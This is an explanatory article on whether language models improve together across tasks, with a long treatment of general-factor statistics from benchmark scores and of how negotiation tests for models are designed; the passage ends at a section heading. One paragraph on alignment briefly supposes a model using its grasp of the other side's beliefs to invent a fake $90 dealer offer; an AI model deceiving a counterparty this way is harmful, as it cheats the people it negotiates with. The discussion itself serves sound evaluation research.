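# Do language models improve together across tasks, negotiation included, and how to test it

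## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many people who follow large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, believe that larger and newer models get better at all tasks together, including negotiation. The belief comes from the scores developers publish on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A new model usually scores higher on most of them. The best-known benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and science, where a marker can check an answer. They seldom cover negotiation or persuasion, so people judge those skills from scores on other tasks. This inference matters in practice because a customer loses money when a model haggles badly on their behalf.

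The belief runs together four claims, and evidence for one can leave the others open.

The correlation claim is that models that score well on one task tend to score well on others, so the models that lead in mathematics also tend to lead in bargaining. To check it, a researcher needs results for many models on many tasks, including negotiation. The researcher can also use these results to compute a general factor, a single number per model that accounts for most of the differences between models. Neither the correlation nor the general factor explains why the scores go together. For example, if one company trains carefully for every task and another trains carelessly, their models' scores will be correlated even if model size plays no part.

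The size claim is that larger models do better than smaller ones in the same family. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, includes models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The natural evidence is a size ladder, which compares models from one family on the same test, with as few differences as possible apart from size. Good size ladders are rare, and even Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, made a looser comparison between a commercial model and a less powerful one from the same company.

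The release claim is that newer models beat older ones. It is the easiest claim to check because release dates are public, and it may be enough for a customer who only wants to know whether to upgrade.

The causal claim, which is the hardest, is that scale itself produces the gain. If a model were retrained with more parameters, data or computation and nothing else changed, it would bargain better. A forecast that bigger training runs will produce better negotiators depends on this claim. If the gain comes from something else, a company might get it with a small model, or might keep building larger models without getting it.

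Performance can be correlated across tasks even if every model is much better at some tasks than others, so the common objection that capabilities are uneven does not refute the correlation claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes current systems' capabilities as "jagged": the systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. But even if every model were poor at a given task, the models could still rank in the same order on it as they do in mathematics.

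### What changes from one model to the next

Scale means the size of a model's training. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the strengths of the connections between units. The training data is the text, and often the images and sound, that the model learns from. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. A developer can therefore use the same compute to train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more, so a model with more parameters has not necessarily had more training.

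The first stage, pre-training, uses most of the data and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of answering. Post-training then shapes how the model follows instructions and behaves. Developers may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can depend on the preferences of human raters or on an automatic check, which suits mathematics and code because a program can verify the result. Heavy use of automatic checks on mathematics and code directly targets scores in those areas, and may or may not also improve bargaining. Rewards from human raters could even make bargaining worse, if raters prefer an agreeable assistant and agreeable negotiators get worse deals.

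Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. Most of it goes into a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its reply. Developers call models that work this way reasoning systems. Users can often turn the amount of compute up or down, so the same model can get different scores. Long reasoning also adds to the training required, since a model has to learn to do it well. A chatbot product may also include a scaffold, software that supplies the model with memory, planning steps or tools, in which case a test of the product is partly a test of the scaffold.

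A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in all of these respects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-4, from 2023. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Better algorithms multiply that by about 80, assuming a threefold improvement every year for four years, and post-training brings the combined increase closer to ten million. These figures are rough, especially the one for post-training, but they show that anyone who compares the two models by date and attributes the whole difference to scale is overlooking better algorithms and post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from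 larger models, more data and more compute in initial training.

The other influences can be subtracted only in part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes growth in compute and better algorithms as "tightly coupled", and some of the algorithmic improvements it examines help more at larger scale. The benefit of such an improvement comes from the algorithm and the compute jointly, so there is no correct way to split it between them.

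Distillation makes this problem worse. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student picks up abilities that the teacher needed a much larger training run to acquire, so it looks unusually capable for its size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which relates models' capabilities to the compute of their final training run, excludes distilled models for this reason. But outsiders often don't know which models are distilled, because many developers disclose little about how they train.

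### Dividing forty dollars

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for a second-hand desk, and the seller will accept no less than $60. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Each side knows only its own. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no sale, and the $40 difference is the surplus they have to divide.

They settle on $75. The buyer pays $25 less than the limit and so claims $25 of the surplus, or 62.5%. The seller receives $15 more than the minimum and claims the remaining 37.5%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses b for the buyer's reservation price, s for the seller's reservation price and p for the price paid. The buyer gains b − p, the seller gains p − s, and the two gains always add up to b − s.

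The limits come from what each party could do instead. For example, a shop might sell an equivalent desk for $100, and a dealer might have offered the seller $60. Negotiation scholars call such a fallback a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. If the dealer had offered $110, no price would suit both sides, and good bargainers would leave without a deal. A buyer who pays $105 when the shop charges $100 has made an irrational acceptance, an agreement that leaves the party accepting it worse off than walking away. A tester who counted only completed deals would mark that purchase as a success.

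Value claimed is the share of the surplus that one party takes. Unlike a mathematics score, it measures performance relative to an opponent, which matters for the correlation claim. The two parties' shares always add up to 100%, so if every model became far better at haggling, the average share in deals between them would still be half. To measure progress over time, a researcher therefore has to keep the opponent fixed.

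### Adding a delivery date

If price is the only issue, every deal between $60 and $100 gives the parties the same $40 in total. A second issue can change that total if one party cares about it more than the other.

Suppose the figures so far assume delivery tomorrow, which requires the seller to hire a van. Next week the seller can borrow one and save $20. The buyer would pay only $5 more to get the desk tomorrow. With delivery next week, the seller's minimum falls to $40, the buyer's maximum falls to $95, and the surplus grows from $40 to $55. At a price of $65, the buyer gains $30 and the seller $25, so both do better than at $75 with delivery tomorrow.

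| Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total surplus | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75, delivery tomorrow | $25 | $15 | $40 | 62.5% |
| $65, delivery next week | $30 | $25 | $55 | 54.5% |
| $62, delivery tomorrow | $38 | $2 | $40 | 95% |

Value created is the total surplus of a deal, usually given as a fraction of the largest surplus the parties could have achieved. If these two delivery dates are the only options, the deals for tomorrow create 40/55 of the possible value, about 73%, and the deal for next week creates all of it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation test based on business-school exercises, defines the same quantities for contracts with any number of terms. A party's surplus is what the contract is worth to that party minus what its BATNA is worth. The sum of the surpluses is the "total pie", and each party's part of it is its "pie share".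 The job-offer exercises cover salary, bonus, start date, location and benefits, and the recruiter and the candidate want the same thing on some of these terms.

Creating value and claiming it take different skills. To find the trade over delivery, a negotiator has to learn what the other side cares about, by asking or by inferring it from the offers. Getting the $62 deal mainly takes holding firm on price. That deal wastes $15 that the parties could have shared, but it still leaves the buyer with more money than the efficient deal at $65. Which of two models ranks higher can therefore depend on whether a researcher reports value created or value claimed. A test with price as its only issue cannot measure skill at creating value, since every acceptable deal creates all the value available.

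### Ability and the tendency to use it

A seller who accepts $62 may be unable to get more, or she may be able to hold out but dislike doing so. The difference matters for language models because training can change a model's ability to get a better price without changing its inclination to hold out, or the reverse.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A tester cannot make a model try, and can only write instructions, offer examples or train it further, and then observe the result. A model that has the capability may therefore fail because the tester chose the wrong instructions.

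A tendency, or propensity, is what a model is inclined to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the contrast in mathematical form. For an ability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the level of the ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty. When θ equals b the chance of success is one half, and it rises from there towards certainty. More ability always helps. For a tendency they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

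P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The resulting curve is hill-shaped, with success likely when the tendency lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and unlikely outside that range. The factor A sets the height of the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the best option, the even chance of $30, without making any arithmetic error.

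Readiness to concede plausibly has the same shape. A seller who gives way at once sells the desk for $62, and one who never gives way may lose the buyer. If post-training moved a model from conceding very readily to conceding moderately, its bargaining score would rise without any change in its ability, and a further push in the same direction could lower the score again. There is also more than one such tendency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats cooperativeness, a preference for joint outcomes, as separate from competitiveness, a preference for relative advantage, and an agent can be high in both. Cooperativeness should show mainly in the value that a model creates, and competitiveness in the value that it claims.

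A model's score on a persuasion task can easily reflect its propensities rather than its capabilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, and so is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A larger model that refuses to write a misleading appeal may score below a smaller one that complies. The low score is evidence about its refusals, but offers little evidence of how persuasive it could be. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, lists capabilities and propensities as separate things to assess and warns that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

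Alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, is largely a matter of tendency. Some alignment tests do measure ability, such as whether a model can recognise a deceptive argument, and it is at least natural to expect bigger models to score higher on those. But greater ability does not determine whether a model will itself deceive anyone. A model that keeps good track of what the other side believes can use that skill to discover that the buyer does not mind waiting a week for his desk, or to make up a $90 offer from a dealer.

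## How a general factor is extracted from benchmark scores

The calculation begins with a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores spread, so a researcher first standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of +1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model on every benchmark.

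The researcher then computes a correlation for each pair of benchmarks. It is close to 1 when the models that beat the average on one benchmark beat it by a similar margin on the other, close to 0 when the scores are unrelated, and negative when models that score high on one tend to score low on the other. Pearson's correlation uses the size of the margins, while Spearman's uses only the models' ranks. The correlations form a square table called the correlation matrix.

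This method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed a single quantity behind them, which he called g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies the method to language models. He also draws on the long debate about g to distinguish a general factor that is only a regularity in a table of scores from one that is a real capacity causing that regularity.

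### From correlations to a first component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across models when the squared weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, and a component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by that number.

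Take three benchmarks, each with a correlation of 0.7 with the other two:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Science | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

Because the three are interchangeable, the first component gives them equal weights of 1/√3, or about 0.58. Its variance is a third of the sum of all nine entries in the table:

λ₁ = (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4

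The first component therefore accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance. The other two have eigenvalues of 0.3 and account for 10% each. A model with standardised scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 gets a general-factor score of 2.7/√3, about 1.6.

The 80% depends partly on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of K benchmarks correlates at r, the first component's share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/K. With r = 0.7, that is 80% for three benchmarks and 73% for ten. Even with three uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain a third of the variance, so shares computed from different numbers of benchmarks are not directly comparable.

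Chance raises the first component's share of the variance further when there are few models. The standard check is Horn's parallel analysis, which shuffles each column of the table separately to remove any real relationship between them, runs the PCA again, and repeats this thousands of times. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue exceeded 2.06 in one shuffle out of twenty, so noise alone can produce a "general factor" with 41% of the variance. His actual data gave a first eigenvalue of 4.50, far above what shuffling produces.

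### How factor analysis differs

PCA re-describes the scores, including whatever errors they contain. Factor analysis starts from a model of how the scores arise:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f is its levels on one or more unseen factors, and L is the table of loadings, which show how strongly each benchmark reflects each factor. The last term, e, covers anything specific to a single benchmark, such as an odd answer format or mistakes in the answer key. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that PCA amounts to the same equation with e set to zero.

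If one factor underlies the three benchmarks above and each has loading ℓ, any two correlate at ℓ². A correlation of 0.7 therefore requires a loading of √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor then explains 70% of each benchmark's variance, and e accounts for the other 30%. PCA gives 80% for the same data because its first component also absorbs some of the variance specific to individual benchmarks. Some researchers report a factor's share of the common variance alone, excluding e, which makes the factor look larger still.

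In an exploratory analysis, the data determine all the loadings. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which benchmarks belong to which factor and checks whether the scores fit. When there are several factors, the researcher also chooses a rotation, which turns the axes of the solution without changing how well it fits, much as the same point on a map can be measured north and east or along two diagonal streets. The same scores may show one dominant factor under one rotation and several moderate, correlated factors under another. A study that reports three abilities and one that reports a single general ability may therefore be more compatible than they seem.

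### The results of 2023 and 2024

The early studies cover models that are now several generations old and are of interest mainly for their methods. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language model tests. The models had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, and the newest dated from early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. An exploratory analysis produced three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning.

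With about as many tasks as models, the fit was poor. A common index of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The logarithm of model size correlated positively with all three factors (0.49 to 0.70). Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, one change to a model can raise one ability and lower another, and a single score per model would hide this.

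Ilić and Gignac came closer to a single factor in 2024. As Kearns describes their study, they took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They first tried to fit separate abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but the fit was not acceptable. The version that did fit had a narrow factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, and a general factor on which every benchmark loaded heavily. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and the factor explained about 66% of the variance (0.81 squared). Parameter count accounted for only 25% of the differences between models on this factor.

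Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted a tool for prediction. They applied PCA to 77 base models from 21 families, scored on eight benchmarks that included academic knowledge, school mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. They then related the components to training compute:

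S ≈ θ log C + ν

S is a model's position on a component, C is its training compute, and θ and ν differ between families. Within a family, a straight line of this kind accounted for more than 90% of the differences on the first component. The lines differed between families because some developers got more capability from the same compute. The finding supports the size claim for this battery, but only for models before post-training.

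Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict performance on tasks outside the battery. From models weaker than GPT-3.5, they forecast how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They had agent scores for the weaker models, so they could fit the relationship before extending it to GPT-4. Predicting bargaining from mathematics has the same form, but someone who has only mathematics and coding scores has no data from which to estimate the link to bargaining.

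### Epoch's index and its units

The most widely used general score today comes from a related calculation. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for models that may never have taken the same tests. For each model m and benchmark b, it assumes:

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for abilities. Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the curve's steepness. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

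Models that take two benchmarks make it possible to put both on the same scale. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0 and every α is 1. A model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 2. If that model scores 50% on a new benchmark, the new benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. A later model that takes only the new benchmark and scores 73% then has a capability of 3, and would be expected to score 95% on the old one. The index can therefore compare models from different years, even after the old tests have become too easy to separate them.

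OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts OpenAI's current flagship at 167. The 17-point difference may not measure an amount of progress in the way that 17 degrees measures an amount of warming.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against that reading. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature. Epoch, for example, at first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale. More seriously, the assumed curve determines which gaps count as equal. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. On Epoch's curve, the second gap is twice the first. On an asymmetric S-curve called a Gompertz curve, it is about 2.7 times the first. The benchmark scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which ratio is true of the models'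 ability.

New benchmarks add to the difficulty because people design them to separate the models available at the time. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, raw scores could keep rising steadily. With the index, we can distinguish this from real progress only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, stretched or shifted.

The objection barely changes the order of the models. By the essay's estimate, the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models. Spearman's correlation is enough to test the correlation claim, because the test only requires knowing whether models that rank high on the index also rank high in bargaining. The objection does rule out statements such as "bargaining improves half as fast as general capability" until someone justifies the units of both measures.

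### Models released years apart

Epoch AI has also published the correlations between benchmarks in its database. Across pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common, the median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference between the last two figures makes a single index look reasonable and seems to support the idea that skills rise together.

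Much of such a correlation can come from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose that, among models of the same year, scores on two benchmarks are completely unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the yearly averages on both rise in step, with a standard deviation of 10 points across the years. Someone who pools all the years will find a correlation of

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.80

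although knowing how a model did on one benchmark would say nothing about how it did on the other compared with its contemporaries. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. Its data for one test of long tasks run from GPT-2 XL, of 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, of 2025, and two models so far apart will come out in the same order on almost any benchmark. Another test in the database covers only models released since December 2024, and there the rankings have more room to disagree.

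Krakauer measured how much of the general factor depends on release dates. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025, mostly from the developers' own reports. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: academic knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. After this adjustment, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71.

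The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline in how consistently the same models led across benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers' methods diverging, after a period in which they all trained larger versions of the same design.

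That explanation is plausible, but the data are a weak test of it. The first period lasted 13 months and the second six, so a general upward trend had more time to inflate the first period's correlations. Higher scores also bring models closer to the maximum, where a benchmark no longer separates them well. Seven models per period is also very few. Krakauer gives a still lower figure, 64%, for models released after September 2024, but it is based on a shorter battery and only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would have explained at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. His parallel analysis finds only one factor in each of the two earlier periods, but it does not test whether 92% and 77% really differ.

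Krakauer also concludes that skills trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark forces negative ones elsewhere. This constraint alone makes the average correlation about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The average is therefore no evidence that getting better at one task makes a model worse at another. But competition mathematics and graduate-level science kept a correlation of 0.59, and school mathematics and programming kept one of 0.53, so smaller groups of related skills may exist beneath the general factor.

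### Removing size from the correlation

Release date is one influence that benchmarks share, and compute is another. A partial correlation shows how closely two measures x and y still go together once a researcher has removed the part of each that a third measure z predicts:

r(xy, without z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with the logarithm of training compute, the result is

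(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 = 0.28

Before adjusting for compute, one benchmark accounts for 64% of the variance in the other (0.80 squared). Among models with the same compute, it accounts for about 8%. A customer choosing between two models of similar size could therefore learn little about one skill from the other.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If each benchmark's correlation with compute were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.44. Outsiders also have to estimate the compute of many commercial models, and errors in those estimates leave some of compute's influence in the partial correlation. A low partial correlation is ambiguous too, because controlling for compute removes the shared pattern whether compute raises each skill separately or builds one general ability that both tasks draw on.

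Kearns adjusted for size, measured by parameter count, in a much larger sample. He used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. For each group, he fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of size. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the group. After he subtracted the scores predicted from size, the average rank correlation between groups fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

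Models of the same size in this sample that did well on some puzzles thus still tended to do well on many others. Parameter count measures only part of scale, though, and differences in training data or distillation may explain some of the remaining 0.48. The sample also includes many closely related models, of the kind Ilić and Gignac removed, so it provides less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

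Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is a proxy for model size. A conventional factor analysis of his data gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. His method, which lets size influence the factors directly and transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shape of the curves, gave three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. He takes this split as proof that the dominant factor was illusory.

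His results suggest that the factor split because he transformed the scores, not because he added size. A version he fitted with transformed scores but no information about size already had three main factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved two measures of fit that reward simpler explanations and slightly worsened the others. His method also allows the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still underlie all three.

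He then tested prediction, which is more relevant to bargaining. He left out one group of puzzles at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted group to fit how those scores depend on ability. With that fit, he predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his method, 1.47 with abilities estimated by PCA, and 3.56 with parameter count alone. One group of puzzles accounted for about 70% of the difference between the first two, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). If these results hold elsewhere, a model's scores on similar tasks predict its performance on a new one better than its size does. But every task was a multiple-choice puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show how similar the tasks must be.

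### Batteries without bargaining

Whether a general factor says anything about negotiation depends first on whether negotiation was among the tasks that produced it.

| Study | Models | Tasks or benchmarks | Main result | Negotiation or persuasion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together | None |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, about 66% | None reported |
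| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80% | None |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Dominant factor, 72% of common variance | None |
| Krakauer | 39, of which 19 complete | 14, of which 5 in the main analysis | First component, 90%, or 77% without the time trend | None among those he names |

The tasks in these batteries that come closest to testing social skill are recognising sarcasm, judging the tone of film reviews and spotting abusive comments. In each, the model classifies a finished text and never has to respond to another party with different goals.

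Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a similar pattern when it applies PCA to the scores behind the index, using only benchmarks from 2023 or later. The first component explains about half of the variance, less than in the older studies. The benchmarks with the largest weights in this component test science, mathematics, programming, puzzles and games, and none of them tests bargaining or persuasion. Epoch filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which may make the models look more uniform than they are.

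If a battery has no bargaining test, its correlations put almost no limit on how bargaining scores relate to the general factor. If we add a bargaining test that has the same correlation c with each of the three benchmarks that correlate at 0.7, any c between −0.89 and 0.89 is mathematically possible. Bargaining scores could correlate strongly with the general factor, not at all or negatively, and the original three correlations would be the same.

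A large first component would not settle the matter either, even if the battery included bargaining. If bargaining were unrelated to the other three benchmarks, the first eigenvalue would still be 2.4, now out of 4. A researcher could correctly report a general factor that explained 60% of the variance, although bargaining had no part in it. The bargaining test's loading would show whether bargaining shares the factor. Low correlations occur even among ordinary benchmarks. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, and two groups of puzzles in the data that Kearns used correlated at only 0.11.

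Anyone who extends the factor to bargaining without such a test is assuming something about why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Bargaining would improve without special effort in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would improve only if a developer trained for it.

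An older version of the contingent view dates from 1916, when, as Krakauer recalls, Godfrey Thomson answered Spearman by showing that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If every benchmark used ten independent skills in equal measure and any two benchmarks had seven in common, their correlation would be 0.7, as in the example with the eigenvalue of 2.4. A bargaining test that used few of those skills would correlate only weakly with the rest.

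Epoch AI's second component offers a little evidence for the contingent view. It gives high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it and GPT-5 lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. But the component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and Epoch AI calls the evidence weak.

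A better test would use a task that developers have not trained for and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. Epoch suggests this but notes that outsiders cannot be sure which tasks are unfamiliar to a model, because they do not know its training data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) came close to such a test in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They first confirmed a general factor in 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, working memory and adapting to a changed rule. Results on these tests correlated positively with the standard benchmarks but also reflected abilities that those benchmarks miss. The same design would work for bargaining. Some researchers have already compared bargaining scores with scores on MMLU, a widely used test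 of academic knowledge, and others have compared safety benchmarks with a general factor.

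## How a bargaining test is built

Whether bargaining follows the general factor depends partly on how researchers measure it. A mathematics benchmark needs only questions and an answer key, while a bargaining test also needs an opponent, some information to hide from each side, and a rule for deciding when the parties have agreed and on what. These choices determine which skills affect the score and which mistakes a tester can notice.

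### From one price to several issues

The simplest test is a sale in which price is the only issue. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes one in NegotiationArena, an open platform on which language models bargain with each other. The object cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency to make, the buyer will pay up to 60, and the two have ten rounds to agree. Like the price-only sale of the desk, the game measures only which side claims more of a fixed surplus.

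In another game on the platform, one player starts with 25 X tokens and 5 Y tokens, the other starts with the reverse, and both are told to maximise their total resources. Every token one player gains is one the other loses. GPT-4 nevertheless often offered ten of its plentiful tokens for three scarce ones, giving diversification as its reason. The scoring counts every token equally, which makes this a bad trade. But the goal was vague, so the result may reflect how GPT-4 interpreted it more than how well GPT-4 bargains.

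In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave each side a private table showing how many points every possible term was worth to it. By changing the tables, they could vary how far the parties' interests conflict. They illustrate this with two people sharing a pizza, who may compete for slices, both want more cheese, or trade slices for a thicker crust, much as the buyer and seller of the desk traded a lower price for later delivery. Only the last two cases, where both people can gain, let a tester see whether a model finds extra value. The models in the study had the most trouble with such cooperative games.

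A test with more than two parties can also show whether a model can build a deal that a group will support. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) adapted an exercise for teaching negotiation. In their Scoreable Games, six parties discuss a planned sports complex and must settle five issues, such as its ecological impact and compensation for nearby cities. The options combine into 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it needs. The complex's developer makes the opening proposal and, after 24 rounds of discussion, the final one. The negotiation succeeds if at least five parties get their minimum, including the two that hold a veto. A tester can raise the minimums to make the game harder for better models.

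### Secrets, and deals that should fail

When neither side can see what the other wants, a model has to infer it from the conversation. To check this, Davidson and colleagues had each model write a private note before every message, stating which terms it would accept and which it thought the other side would accept. If a model writes that the other side would settle for three slices and then offers five, the tester can use the note to distinguish this unnecessary concession from a wrong guess about the other side. In games against copies of themselves, GPT-4 scored 0.92 out of 1 for making offers consistent with its stated beliefs about the other side, and Google's chat-bison scored 0.61.

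In all three designs, an acceptable deal always exists. A model that is strongly inclined to agree can therefore do reasonably well, because agreeing usually beats leaving with nothing. This inclination hurts the model when no price suits both sides, as with the dealer's $110 offer for the desk. Bergemann and colleagues built a test in which about a third of the scenarios have no price that suits both sides.

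### Telling an offer from a remark

If a seller writes that she might take $70 for a quick sale, a program cannot easily tell whether she has made an offer. NegotiationArena therefore makes the models label the parts of each reply. A program then forwards the message and the proposed trade, but not the reasoning, to the other player.

Davidson and colleagues let the models write more freely but told them to signal agreement with a fixed phrase. They counted a soft agreement when the two models' private notes matched, and a hard agreement when both models also used the phrase. Playing against copies of itself, Anthropic's Claude 2 reached soft agreement in 61% of games and hard agreement in 26%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the figures were 46% and 40%. Claude 2 had the highest soft agreement rate of all the models and GPT-3.5 had the highest hard agreement rate, although remembering a phrase has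 little to do with bargaining.

### The opponent and the order of play

A model can bargain with a copy of itself (self-play), with different models (cross-play) or with people. Zhu and colleagues use all three in PieArena. The result also depends on who moves first. Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 games for each pair of models in each order. In the token game, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second. Testing only one order would have made whichever model moved second look like the better bargainer. Careful tests therefore have every model play both roles and move both first and second.

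A weak opponent can make a model's result look better or worse. In about a fifth of its games as seller, GPT-3.5 misread its production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get, which would give the buyer the whole surplus. Its mistake hurt its opponent in one game about dividing $100, where both players get nothing if they fail to agree. GPT-4 offered an equal split, and GPT-3.5 answered with an impossible exchange of money. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but it changed its own proposal in doing so and ended up offering GPT-3.5 most of the money.

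### Two attempts to repeat the Scoreable Games

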